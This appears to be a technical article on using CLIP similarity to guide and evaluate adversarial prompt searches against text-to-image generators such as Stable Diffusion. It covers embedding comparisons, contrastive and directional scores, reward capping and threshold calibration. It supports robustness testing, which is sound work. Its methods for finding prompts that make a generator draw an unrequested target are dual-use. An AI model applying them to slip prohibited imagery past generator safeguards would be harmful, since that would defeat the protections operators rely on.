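# CLIP similarity as a guide for adversarial prompt search: how the score works, where it misleads and how to check it

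## What CLIP measures and how it connects to image generators

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The text encoder turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the image encoder turns a picture into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned pictures from the web so that a picture and a fitting caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. The CLIP similarity of two texts, two pictures, or a text and a picture is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

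CLIP similarity is fast to compute, which makes it attractive to people who test text-to-image generators, programs that produce a picture from a written prompt. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, scored roughly 4,000 pairs of picture and caption a minute on a single consumer graphics card. A tester looking for odd strings of words that make a generator draw a teapot could generate and inspect pictures for every candidate, but it is much faster to search for strings whose embedding lies near the embedding of "a teapot" and generate pictures only for the best few. Whether this shortcut works depends on what CLIP similarity captures and how much of that information reaches the generator.

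### Training on pictures and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image and caption pairs. They collected the pairs using a list of 500,000 search queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. They first had a network predict each caption word for word, but it learned three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. They then switched to the easier task of matching each picture with its whole caption, which the network learned four times faster than the baseline. A drawback of this task is that an embedding doesn't have to account for every word of a caption, because the right caption only has to match the picture better than the other captions it is compared with.

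A common version of the image encoder, ViT-B/32, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and outputs 512 numbers. The text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds start and end markers. It then computes a vector for each position, using only that position and the ones before it. The vector at the end marker can therefore depend on the whole text, and CLIP uses it to summarize the prompt. A final linear map projects this vector into the space that texts and images share.

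For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors don't affect it.

Training works on batches of $N$ pairs (32,768 in OpenAI's case), which allow $N^2$ pairings of a picture with a caption, of which $N$ are right. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length 1 so that their product is the cosine. One half of the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is then

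$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction turns the cosines between picture $i$ and all $N$ captions into shares that add up to 1. The true caption's share serves as the probability that the model assigns to it. The other half of the loss does the same for one caption and all $N$ pictures, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two halves.

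The divisor $\tau$ is the temperature, and a small $\tau$ magnifies the differences between cosines. Radford and colleagues let training adjust $\tau$, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that $\tau$ is 1/100 in the finished model, so training ended at the cap.

A small example shows what the factor of 100 does. Take one photograph and two captions, with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25. The raw values look nearly the same. Multiplied by 100 they become 30 and 25, and the probability of the caption with the higher cosine is

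$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}\approx 0.993$$

or about 99.3%. At the starting temperature of 0.07 the same two cosines would give 67%, and with no scaling at all 51%. A difference of 0.05 between two captions for the same picture is a large one by CLIP's standards.

But the 99.3% only ranks the two captions against each other. Cosines of 0.10 and 0.05 would give the same figure, though both captions might then be poor matches. The figure also depends on the number of captions. In a full training batch, with all 32,767 wrong captions at 0.25, the true caption at 0.30 would get a share of less than half a percent, and would need a lead of about 0.10 to reach 50%. The loss therefore rewards a lead over the other captions, however high or low the cosines are.

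### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

This helps to explain why a photograph and a good caption for it tend to score around 0.3, even though a cosine can go up to 1. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value and generally saw values between zero and about 0.4, so they multiply the cosine by 2.5 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1. Others don't rescale it. For generated pictures, *Faster Diffusion* (2023) puts typical values at around 0.3 without the factor and 0.75 with it, so anyone who sees a "CLIP score" of 0.75 should check whether it includes the factor.

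The low values come partly from the modality gap, the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. Liang and colleagues measured it on 5,000 photographs and their captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and found that the centres of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart. Because all the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between any two is $2(1-\cos)$. The average squared distance between matched pairs cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the centres, about 0.67, so their average cosine cannot exceed $1-0.67/2$, or about 0.66. Average scores presumably fall below this limit because individual pictures and captions scatter around their centres, as a ten-word caption leaves out most of what a photograph contains.

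Within each region, embeddings are much closer together. At the final layer of CLIP's encoders, Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 between arbitrary pairs of images and 0.51 between arbitrary pairs of captions. If the finished embeddings behave like that layer, two unrelated captions typically score higher than a photograph and its own caption. A cosine of 0.5 between two texts is not on the same scale as a cosine of 0.3 between a text and an image.

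Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to both initialization and training. An untrained network squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, two networks with different random weights produce different cones, and the loss then keeps the cones apart. When they trained a small model from an ordinary initialization, its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In another model, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings first, and training widened its gap from 0.04 to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap entirely to this kind of training, because a gap remained in a simulation that removed the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists more possible causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biased data, and criticizes most of the evidence for relying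 on small numbers of pairs.

For someone reading scores, the cause of the gap matters less than whether to correct for it. One possible correction is to subtract the gap after training, but *Decipher the Modality Gap* points to two attempts in which narrowing it could make CLIP worse at its tasks. Liang and colleagues got slightly better image classification on some datasets by widening it. Crafted images can also sit in the empty space between the image and text regions and score high with captions they do not fit.

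### How a prompt steers a picture

Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator and the usual subject of this research, follows the design proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them, shrinks each training picture to a small grid of numbers. Training adds random noise to that grid, and a second network, the U-Net, learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with a grid of pure noise, removes some of the noise at each of many steps, and expands the cleaned grid into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

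The prompt enters at every step through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$ comes from a location in the half-finished picture. $K$ and $V$ come from the text encoder's output and have one row per token, and $d$ is the length of the rows in $Q$ and $K$. At each location, the layer compares the location's row of $Q$ with every token's row of $K$, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the rows of $V$. A token's weights across all locations form a map of how strongly it influences each part of the picture. *CoCoNO* (2024) shows these maps for a prompt with a cow and a buffalo, and each word's weights are high where its animal stands.

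Rombach and colleagues trained their own text encoder along with the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead uses CLIP's text encoder, which is its only connection to CLIP. The generator does not use CLIP's image encoder and never computes a CLIP similarity.

### The summary vector and the token vectors

Stable Diffusion and CLIP similarity also use different outputs from the text encoder. The similarity compares one summary vector per text, while the U-Net receives the whole sequence of 77 token vectors, including the start and end markers and filler for any positions a short prompt leaves empty. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each token vector holds 768 numbers, so the U-Net receives 59,136 numbers, compared with 768 in the summary vector.

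SDXL, a larger successor, uses the same CLIP text encoder plus a bigger one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). For each token, it takes a vector from the second-to-last layer of each encoder and joins the two end to end. It also uses a summary vector from the bigger encoder.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoders | CLIP ViT-L | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
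| Numbers per token vector | 768 | 2,048 (768 + 1,280) |
| Separate summary vector | none | one, from OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |

Later generators reduce CLIP's role further. According to *Generative Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5, a Google text encoder separate from CLIP.

The summary and the sequence don't always change together. In the text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so appending a few words to "a red apple on a plate" doesn't change the vectors for "red" and "apple". Only the added words, the end marker and the filler after it get new vectors. The summary comes from the end marker, so it can move far towards another concept while the U-Net still receives the same "apple" vector and may well draw an apple. Two prompts may also have similar summaries but differ in a token vector that determines what appears in one corner of the picture.

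One answer is to compare everything the U-Net receives. In *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) join each prompt's token vectors into one long vector and take the cosine similarity between the results. Because this measure compares the vectors position by position, it counts moving a word by one place as a change.

### Adversarial prompts and the two kinds of search

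An adversarial prompt is a prompt, found by search, that makes a generator produce something other than what the prompt appears to ask for. The target concept is the object, style or scene that the tester wants to see instead. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this search, which starts from a sentence $S$ and a fixed set $\mathcal{N}(S)$ of permitted variations, such as a few changed characters or replaced tokens, and looks for the variation $S'$ that maximises some loss.

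The loss decides what kind of search it is. An untargeted search only tries to get away from the original, and anything will do as long as the apple disappears. A targeted search wants a particular replacement, such as a teapot. Shahgir and colleagues cover both with one formula:

$$\mathcal{S}(x)=w_t\cos\big(H(x_{\text{target}}),H(x)\big)-w_s\cos\big(H(x_{\text{source}}),H(x)\big)$$

Here $H$ is the single long vector made up of all the token vectors, $x$ the candidate prompt, $x_{\text{source}}$ the original prompt and $x_{\text{target}}$ a plain prompt for the target. The search is targeted when both weights are 1 and untargeted when $w_t$ is set to 0. When Shahgir and colleagues tried to turn a backpack in a forest into a cabin, some pictures showed people in a forest and others showed a cabin and a backpack. A targeted test counts both as failures, but an untargeted test would count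 the pictures of people as successes because the backpack is gone. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of search produced it.

Under this definition, a prompt that mentions a teapot and produces a teapot isn't adversarial, because it appears to ask for one. Shahgir and colleagues found that their search tended to put the target word itself into the prompt, and when they banned the word, the search found synonyms. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a count in which 56.5% of attacks that replaced whole tokens changed the meaning of the sentence, which is partly why they change only single characters.

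### The chain from prompt to human judgement

Using CLIP similarity to find adversarial prompts relies on every step between the prompt and the score. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, the embedding guides image generation, CLIP scores the resulting image, and the search uses that score as a substitute for a person's judgment of the image.

The same prompt always gives the same embedding. However, the assumption that nearby embeddings mean similar content is unreliable at small distances. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues had CLIP sort news articles by topic and let an attacker change one character in each, accuracy was only 44.5%. Adversarial search exploits this weakness, so testers can expect to find it.

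A perfect text similarity score does not guarantee that the generator will draw the target. Shahgir and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the plain target prompts, whose cosine similarity with the target is 1 by definition, and generated 64 pictures for each. On average, 82% of the pictures matched the prompt in their hand-made set and about 70% in a larger automatic one. An automatic judge decided which pictures matched, so some of the misses may be its errors.

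A search can score the image itself only if it generates images. Many searches instead compare text with text, as in the formula above. They compute the score before any image exists and assume that the image will be consistent with it.

The last step is from CLIP score to human judgement. Hessel and colleagues showed CLIP a photograph with two captions, one of which had a single wrong noun ("motorcycle" for "bicycle"), and it scored the right caption higher 87.2% of the time. Podell and colleagues found that people clearly preferred SDXL's pictures to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 while CLIP scores showed no such improvement, although the picture people prefer needn't be the one that best fits its prompt. The test closest to adversarial prompt search comes from Shahgir and colleagues, who asked three people whether pictures from their object swaps showed the target. CLIP agreed with the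 majority 70% of the time, and InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, agreed 86% of the time. Choosing between two captions is easier than judging one picture, which may explain much of the gap between 87.2% and 70%. But the swap test also differed in that its pictures came from prompts that a search had tuned against CLIP's text encoder.

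## Choosing which embeddings to compare

A tester who wants a picture of a teapot can specify the target with a text description or a photograph. The tester can compare either one with the candidate prompt or with the picture that the prompt produces, which gives four possible comparisons. In the formulas, $E_T$ and $E_I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, $p$ is the candidate prompt, $x$ is a picture that the generator makes from $p$, $t$ is a text describing the target and $r$ is a reference picture of it.

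| Comparison | Formula | Generator must run? | Access needed | What the score cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and target text | $\cos(E_T(p),E_T(t))$ | No | CLIP's text encoder | What the generator draws |
| Prompt and target picture | $\cos(E_T(p),E_I(r))$ | No | Both CLIP encoders | What the generator draws; which part of $r$ the prompt matches |
| Generated picture and target text | $\cos(E_I(x),E_T(t))$ | Yes | The generator's pictures and both CLIP encoders | Often, how the objects in the text relate to each other |
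| Generated picture and target picture | $\cos(E_I(x),E_I(r))$ | Yes | The generator's pictures and CLIP's image encoder | Fine detail; whether the object or its setting causes the match |

### Comparing the prompt with the target

Comparing two texts takes the least compute. The tester computes the target's embedding once, and each candidate then needs one pass through the text encoder. This works even for a generator that the tester cannot run, though the score is more informative if the generator uses the same encoder. The target text itself gets the maximum score of 1, so a search needs extra rules to find anything adversarial, such as the ban on the target word that Shahgir and colleagues tried.

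Some targets are hard to put into words, such as the style of a particular painter. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) compared the candidate prompt with a picture instead. It searched for a prompt that would reproduce a given picture, a task called prompt inversion, by minimising $1-\cos(E_T(p),E_I(r))$. The search took 3,000 steps per prompt and didn't run the generator. The pictures made later used 25 denoising steps each, so generating one at every search step would have added 75,000 denoising steps per prompt.

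A reference picture contains more than the target. A photograph of a teapot may also show a checked tablecloth and morning light, and a prompt can raise its score by matching those details. Using several pictures that have only the target in common should help. Wen and colleagues did this for styles, deriving a single prompt from several pictures in the same style.

Neither comparison involves a generated picture, so a better score may not lead to a better result. In the same experiments, longer prompts always matched the target picture more closely, but beyond about 16 tokens they didn't generate better pictures.

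### Comparing the generated picture with the target

A score that compares the generated picture with the target text is closer to what the tester wants to know. It also works with a commercial generator that only accepts prompts and returns pictures, but a search that follows gradients through the generator needs its weights.

The score now depends on the starting noise as well as the prompt. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) compared generators on 1,000 prompts and found that the random seed changed whether PixArt or Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked higher. If the seed can change a ranking averaged over 1,000 prompts, the score of a single picture is weak evidence about its prompt. The usual remedy is to generate several pictures for each prompt and average their scores.

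The tester also has to compare the picture with the target text, "a teapot", rather than with the adversarial prompt. Much research on image generators compares each picture with the prompt that produced it, which measures how well the generator follows instructions. But if an adversarial prompt appears to ask for an apple and the generator draws an apple, the picture may match its prompt very well even though the attack has failed.

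Even with the right text, the score doesn't reflect all of the text's meaning. According to *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025), many studies have found that CLIP treats a text as a bag of words and doesn't capture which attribute belongs to which object or how the objects are arranged. "A teapot on a book" and "a book on a teapot" may therefore get similar scores for the same picture.

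Which part of the picture the tester scores can matter as much as the text. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing*, compared nine methods for editing pictures from written instructions. They measured CLIP similarity to the target text for both the whole picture and the edited region alone. One method, ITOC, came second on the whole picture with 27.6 (a cosine of 0.276) but last on the edited region with 21.7. If a tester wants an apple replaced by a teapot, the score for the region where the apple stood is probably more informative.

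The remaining option is to compare the generated picture with a reference picture. Wen and colleagues judged their finished prompts this way, using a larger CLIP model that they had not used in the search. Their eight-token prompts averaged between 0.60 and 0.71 on four collections of pictures. These scores are well above the usual 0.3 for a text and a picture because there is no modality gap between two pictures.

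Zhang and Chen left picture-to-picture similarity out of one of their evaluations. They cite earlier work in which it agreed poorly with people's judgements of edited pictures, because CLIP embeddings capture content only coarsely and methods that preserved the original badly could still score high. A coarse measure may be good enough if any teapot will do, but not if the aim is to reproduce one particular painting.

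### Contrastive and directional scores

All four comparisons measure closeness to the target and ignore what the picture showed before. The contrastive score, one of three rewards that Zhang and Chen set out for picture editing, makes the same subtraction as Shahgir and colleagues' formula for a targeted search, but scores the generated picture instead of the prompt. With $s$ as a source text that describes the original content, it is

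$$C(x)=\cos(E_I(x),E_T(t))-\cos(E_I(x),E_T(s))$$

Suppose the source is an apple, the target is a teapot, and two candidate prompts produce pictures A and B.

| | Similarity to target | Similarity to source | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Picture B | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The plain score is 0.02 higher for A, and the contrastive score is 0.10 higher for B. Picture A might show an apple next to a teapot, a teapot shaped like an apple, or neither object. If the two texts are "an apple on a wooden table" and "a teapot on a wooden table", a picture of a bare table partly matches both, and subtracting one similarity from the other removes most of what the table contributes.

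Multiplying the similarities by 100, the multiplier from CLIP's training, and taking a softmax over the two texts would give the target a probability of 88% for picture A and over 99.99% for picture B.

But a picture can get a high contrastive score just by looking nothing like the source. A picture C with similarities of 0.20 to the target and 0.05 to the source would score 0.15 and beat B, although 0.20 is low for a picture that shows a teapot. A tester who uses the contrastive score should therefore also require a minimum similarity to the target.

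Another way to guard against pictures like C is to compare the target with more alternatives than just the source. In *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder to tell 20 kinds of object apart, and used its output to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 to stop drawing one of them. A tester could instead use a classifier like this to look for pictures with a high probability of the target. But it needs training data, and it can't correctly label a picture that shows none of the 20 objects.

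The directional score compares the change in the picture with the change in the text. If $x_0$ is a picture made from the original prompt, it is

$$D(x)=\cos\big(E_I(x)-E_I(x_0),\;E_T(t)-E_T(s)\big)$$

In *StyleGAN-NADA*, Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) used this score to retrain a picture generator from words alone, for example turning a generator of dogs into a generator of cats. When they instead maximised similarity to the target text, the generator learned to add small pixel-level changes that raised the score without making the pictures match the text better. The plain score also doesn't penalise a generator for producing the same high-scoring picture for every input. The directional score discourages this, because the changes from different dogs to one identical cat point in different directions and can't all line up with the change from "dog" to "cat".

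Prompt search is less prone to the first of these problems, the pixel-level changes. Gal and colleagues attribute them to the lack of a fixed generator that tends to produce realistic pictures, and a prompt search keeps the generator fixed. The directional score can still be useful there, because it controls for whatever the two pictures have in common. This works best when the tester makes $x_0$ and $x$ from the same starting noise, so that the difference between them comes from the prompt.

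The two relative scores are more alike than their formulas suggest. If all embeddings have length 1, multiplying out the dot product gives

$$D(x)=\frac{C(x)-C(x_0)}{\|E_I(x)-E_I(x_0)\|\;\|E_T(t)-E_T(s)\|}$$

So the directional score is the gain in the contrastive score divided by the distance the picture's embedding moved and by a constant shared by all candidates. If the original apple picture has a contrastive score of −0.14, picture A gains 0.16 and picture B gains 0.26. B also has the higher directional score unless its embedding moved more than about 1.6 times as far as A's.

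Dividing by the distance penalises changes unrelated to the target, such as a new background. It also lets a tiny change in the right direction score as well as a complete one, so a picture that still mostly shows an apple may get a high directional score. The contrastive score doesn't have this problem.

The directional score also assumes that the change between two texts lines up with the change between the matching pictures, as *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) explains. Subtracting picture from picture and text from text removes any constant offset between the two regions, so the modality gap matters less here. But if the direction from "apple" to "teapot" is different for texts than for pictures, even a perfect swap gets a low score. One variant in the survey replaces the text direction with the difference between a target picture and the average of many source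 pictures.

### CLIPScore and other "CLIP scores"

The best-known published metric of this kind is CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues designed for judging captions. For a caption with embedding $c$ and a picture with embedding $v$, it is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),0)$$

CLIPScore used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and put the words "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, which slightly improved agreement with human ratings. Those ratings compared different captions for a real photograph. A tester of image generators keeps the text fixed and varies the pictures, so the ratings are only indirect evidence that CLIPScore works for judging generated pictures.

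The factor of 2.5 doesn't affect which of two captions scores higher. Any cosine above 0.4 gives a score above 1, and the theoretical maximum is 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) states. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) is wrong to say that the factor confines the score to the range from 0 to 1. Hessel and colleagues chose the factor for ViT-B/32 and warned that larger versions of CLIP might need a different one.

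A second version, RefCLIPScore, also uses human-written captions for the same picture. It is the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the candidate's highest text-to-text similarity to any of those captions, so a candidate has to score well on both. On one set of expert ratings, RefCLIPScore had a rank correlation with human judgement of 53.0 on a scale of 100, compared with 51.2 for CLIPScore. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) also reports the text-to-text similarity alone, as RefOnlyCLIP-S.

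Outside captioning, people use the name "CLIP score" more loosely. Lightning AI's software library documentation, *CLIP Score*, defines it as the cosine multiplied by 100, with the larger ViT-L/14 as the default model. It also uses the name for the similarity between two texts or two pictures. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) also multiplies by 100, and credits the formula to Hessel and colleagues. *Rex* (2025) describes its CLIP score as the cosine similarity between each generated picture and its own prompt. Wen and colleagues use "CLIP score" for the similarity between two pictures.

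| Where the name appears | What it compares | CLIP model | How a cosine of 0.30 appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessel and colleagues | Photograph and caption | ViT-B/32 | 0.75 |
| Lightning AI | Picture and text, two texts or two pictures | ViT-L/14 by default | 30 |
| *Rex* | Generated picture and its own prompt | ViT-L/14 | 0.30 |
| Wen and colleagues | Generated picture and target picture | OpenCLIP ViT-G | 0.30 |

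This makes it easy to misread a number. A "CLIP score" of 0.70 could be a CLIPScore, which means a cosine of 0.28, or a cosine of 0.70 between two pictures, like those Wen and colleagues report. Scores from different CLIP models aren't comparable, even if they use the same formula. A paper should state what it compared, which model it used and which scaling factor it applied. The experiments in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) also log how the pictures were cropped and which random seeds were used.

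### A reward with a cap

Some searches use CLIP similarity as one part of a larger reward. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small language model called Promptist to rewrite people's prompts so that Stable Diffusion would produce more attractive pictures. To keep the pictures relevant, they scored each one against the person's original prompt, not the rewritten one:

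$$R_{\text{rel}}=\min(20\times\text{similarity}-5.6,\;0)$$

This part of the reward is negative for similarities below 0.28 and zero from 0.28 upwards, so a picture at 0.25 gets −0.6 and one at 0.35 gets 0. Hao and colleagues chose these numbers to suit the range in which CLIP similarities usually fall. The rest of the reward is the gain in an automatic aesthetic score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's earlier behaviour.

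The cap stops the search from earning ever more reward by raising similarity. Without it, a rise from 0.28 to 0.33 would earn 1.0. Promptist raised the average aesthetic score on a collection of real users' prompts by 0.79, from 5.47 to 6.26, so an uncapped search could have earned more from a modest rise in similarity than from making the pictures look better. One would also expect to find pictures that fool CLIP among those with very high similarities.

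Hao and colleagues capped each picture's reward before averaging. If one picture scores 0.32 and another 0.24, their average score of 0.28 would earn a reward of 0. But the separate rewards are 0 and −0.8, which average to −0.4, so a high-scoring picture can't make up for a low-scoring one.

However, the cap doesn't guarantee that similarity reaches 0.28. On the same collection, average similarity fell from 0.28 for the original prompts to 0.26 for Promptist's versions. Going by the averages, this lowered the relevance score by about 0.4, less than the aesthetic gain of 0.79. Hao and colleagues considered pictures at around 0.26 relevant enough. A tester who needs the target to be present should make its presence a separate requirement instead of adding it to other rewards.

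The cap also doesn't distinguish between pictures that reach 0.28 by fitting the text and those that reach it by exploiting CLIP's weaknesses. Both get the same zero, and below 0.28 the incentive to exploit those weaknesses is unchanged. The aesthetic score has no cap and is also computed from CLIP embeddings, so over-optimisation (raising a proxy past the point where what it stands for still improves) can happen there instead. The penalty for drifting is meant to limit this.

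The formula takes the plain cosine as its input. If CLIPScore were used instead, the reward would reach zero at a cosine of only 0.112, and almost any picture would pass.

Finally, the cap does not encourage variety. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, used the same capped reward and found that training a model to maximise it often led to similar endings on every prompt. The same pattern appears in Promptist's own examples, where Hao and colleagues print four rewritten prompts next to their pictures, about a rabbit, a railway, a wet roof and dancing cats, and all four add "artstation". An ending that makes almost any picture more attractive raises the reward for every prompt, as long as it doesn't reduce relevance too much. Yun and colleagues instead trained their model to produce prompts in proportion to their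 reward, so that it would keep several good prompts and not only the best one. Variety also matters to a robustness tester, because prompts that all use the same trick reveal only one weakness.

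## Reading a score: normal values, blind spots and images that fool CLIP

A good match scores about 0.3, but a picture that has nothing to do with its prompt also scores well above zero, so reading a score requires knowing both values. Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, generated pictures from 10,000 captions of everyday scenes and found an average similarity of 0.314 between picture and caption. They then translated the captions into Finnish, which the generator handled poorly, and compared the new pictures with the original English captions. The average fell to 0.164. Some Finnish prompts worked, particularly those with the word "pizza", which is the same in both languages, so the average for complete misses is probably a little lower.

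Scores for ten famous paintings fall in much the same range. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) compared each painting with all ten titles, using a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14 at 336 by 336 pixels). The paintings scored 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles and 0.03 to 0.20 with the others. An image of random noise scored 0.12 to 0.18 with the titles, so a score of 0.15 doesn't indicate even a faint resemblance.

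Any threshold between 0.20 and 0.27 would sort these paintings perfectly, but Freiberger and colleagues chose the paintings because they are so distinctive. Similar objects are harder to tell apart. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) tested how well CLIPScore separates correct captions from captions with one wrong but related noun. Average precision, which would be 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.707 with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and 0.763 with the much larger ViT-H/14.

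### Setting a threshold for one target

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a generated picture shows a church. To choose a threshold for this, the tester needs a set of labelled pictures and can build that set as follows.

1. Choose the encoder, the way of cropping the pictures and the exact target text, such as "a photo of a church", and keep them fixed.
2. Use the generator under test to make pictures of churches, of close confusions such as castles, and of unrelated things such as bowls of fruit.
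3. Ask at least two people whether each picture shows a church, without showing them the scores. Go by their answers and not by the prompt, because generators often fail to draw what a prompt asks for.
4. Score every picture and plot the scores of churches, close confusions and unrelated pictures separately.
5. Decide what share of pictures without a church may pass (the false-positive rate), and set the threshold at the score that only this share exceeds. Then count how many real churches fall below it.

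With 200 pictures that show no church and a permitted error rate of 5%, the simplest choice is a threshold that 10 of them exceed. But 10 out of 200 is only an estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* describes a more careful method, which it uses to find wrong words in captions. The method computes an upper bound on the true error rate for each possible threshold. It then picks the most lenient threshold at which the bound stays within the permitted rate, provided it also does so at every stricter threshold. For 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%, a binomial calculation gives a limit of 4 pictures out of 200 above the threshold.

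The 5% should apply to the close confusions alone. If the 200 pictures are 100 castles and 100 bowls of fruit, the 10 that pass may all be castles, which would make the rate for castles 10% even though the overall rate is 5%.

The guarantee also depends on later pictures being similar to the calibration pictures. Pictures from adversarial prompts may differ, because a search tends to select unusual pictures that happen to score high. It helps to add pictures from earlier searches to the calibration set and have people label them like the rest. The rate applies to a single picture, so a search that tries thousands of candidates has thousands of chances for one to pass by mistake.

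A strict threshold can also reject successful pictures, because CLIP sometimes gives low scores to pairs that people recognise. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) had people and CLIP ViT-B/32 match a video frame with one of four utterances, or an utterance with one of four frames. When the correct pair had low similarity, CLIP was almost always wrong, while people were right about as often as they would be by guessing. As similarity increased, people's accuracy started to rise at lower scores than CLIP's did. A tester who reports only the false-positive rate leaves out how many successful pictures the threshold rejected.

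### Why the threshold does not carry over

A threshold chosen for one target may not suit another. At 0.30, only two of the ten paintings would pass with their own titles, the *Mona Lisa* (0.32) and *Las Meninas* (0.33). *VIRO* (2026), which uses CLIP to check whether an object is present, notes that labels common in CLIP's training data, such as "person" and "car", typically get higher scores than rare ones. It therefore sets a separate threshold for each label by scoring a sample of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and deriving the threshold from the highest scores. This needs no human labelling, but if the sample contains no picture of the target, the highest scores will come from pictures of things that look like it.

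A threshold chosen for one encoder doesn't carry over to another either. CLIP's training rewards only scoring the matching caption above the others, so two encoders can rank pictures equally well but give a good match quite different scores.

Even rewording the target text requires a new threshold. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) show a photograph where CLIP's choice between "dog" and "frog" changes when "a photo of a" is replaced with "photograph of the". They report that changing the template this way can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%.

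### Word order and relations

Calibration can't help if the encoder doesn't detect the difference the tester cares about. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tests for this with 1,776 pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin. On average, only 8% of the pixels differ between the two pictures. Each picture has its own caption, so each pair gives four similarities, two for correct picture-caption matches and two for wrong ones. An encoder passes if both correct matches score higher than both wrong ones. Guessing would pass one time in six (16.7%), because 4 of the 24 possible orders of four scores put the correct matches on top.

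All 22 encoders did worse than that. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 passed 4.4% of the time, and the best encoder, a version of Google's SigLIP 2, passed 13.9%. The results depended heavily on the kind of change. When one object changed colour, the encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the time. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of the time, while DreamLIP, which was trained with detailed captions, passed 18.6%. After a swap, both captions mention the same colours and objects, so an encoder can only tell them apart by representing which colour belongs to which object.

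An encoder that gave the same caption the higher score for both pictures would fail every time. Scores this far below chance therefore don't establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong pairing. Their breakdown of an older test, What's Up, shows CLIP ViT-B/32 favoring the same caption in this way. The test uses photographs of two objects, and the model had to choose between opposite prepositions for the same photograph, or between two photographs for the same caption.

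| Correct relation | Chose the right caption for a photograph | Chose the right photograph for a caption |
|---|---|---|
| on | 92.2% | 74.8% |
| under | 22.3% | 36.9% |
| left of | 90.7% | 49.8% |
| right of | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| in front of | 80.4% | 38.2% |
| behind | 10.8% | 63.7% |

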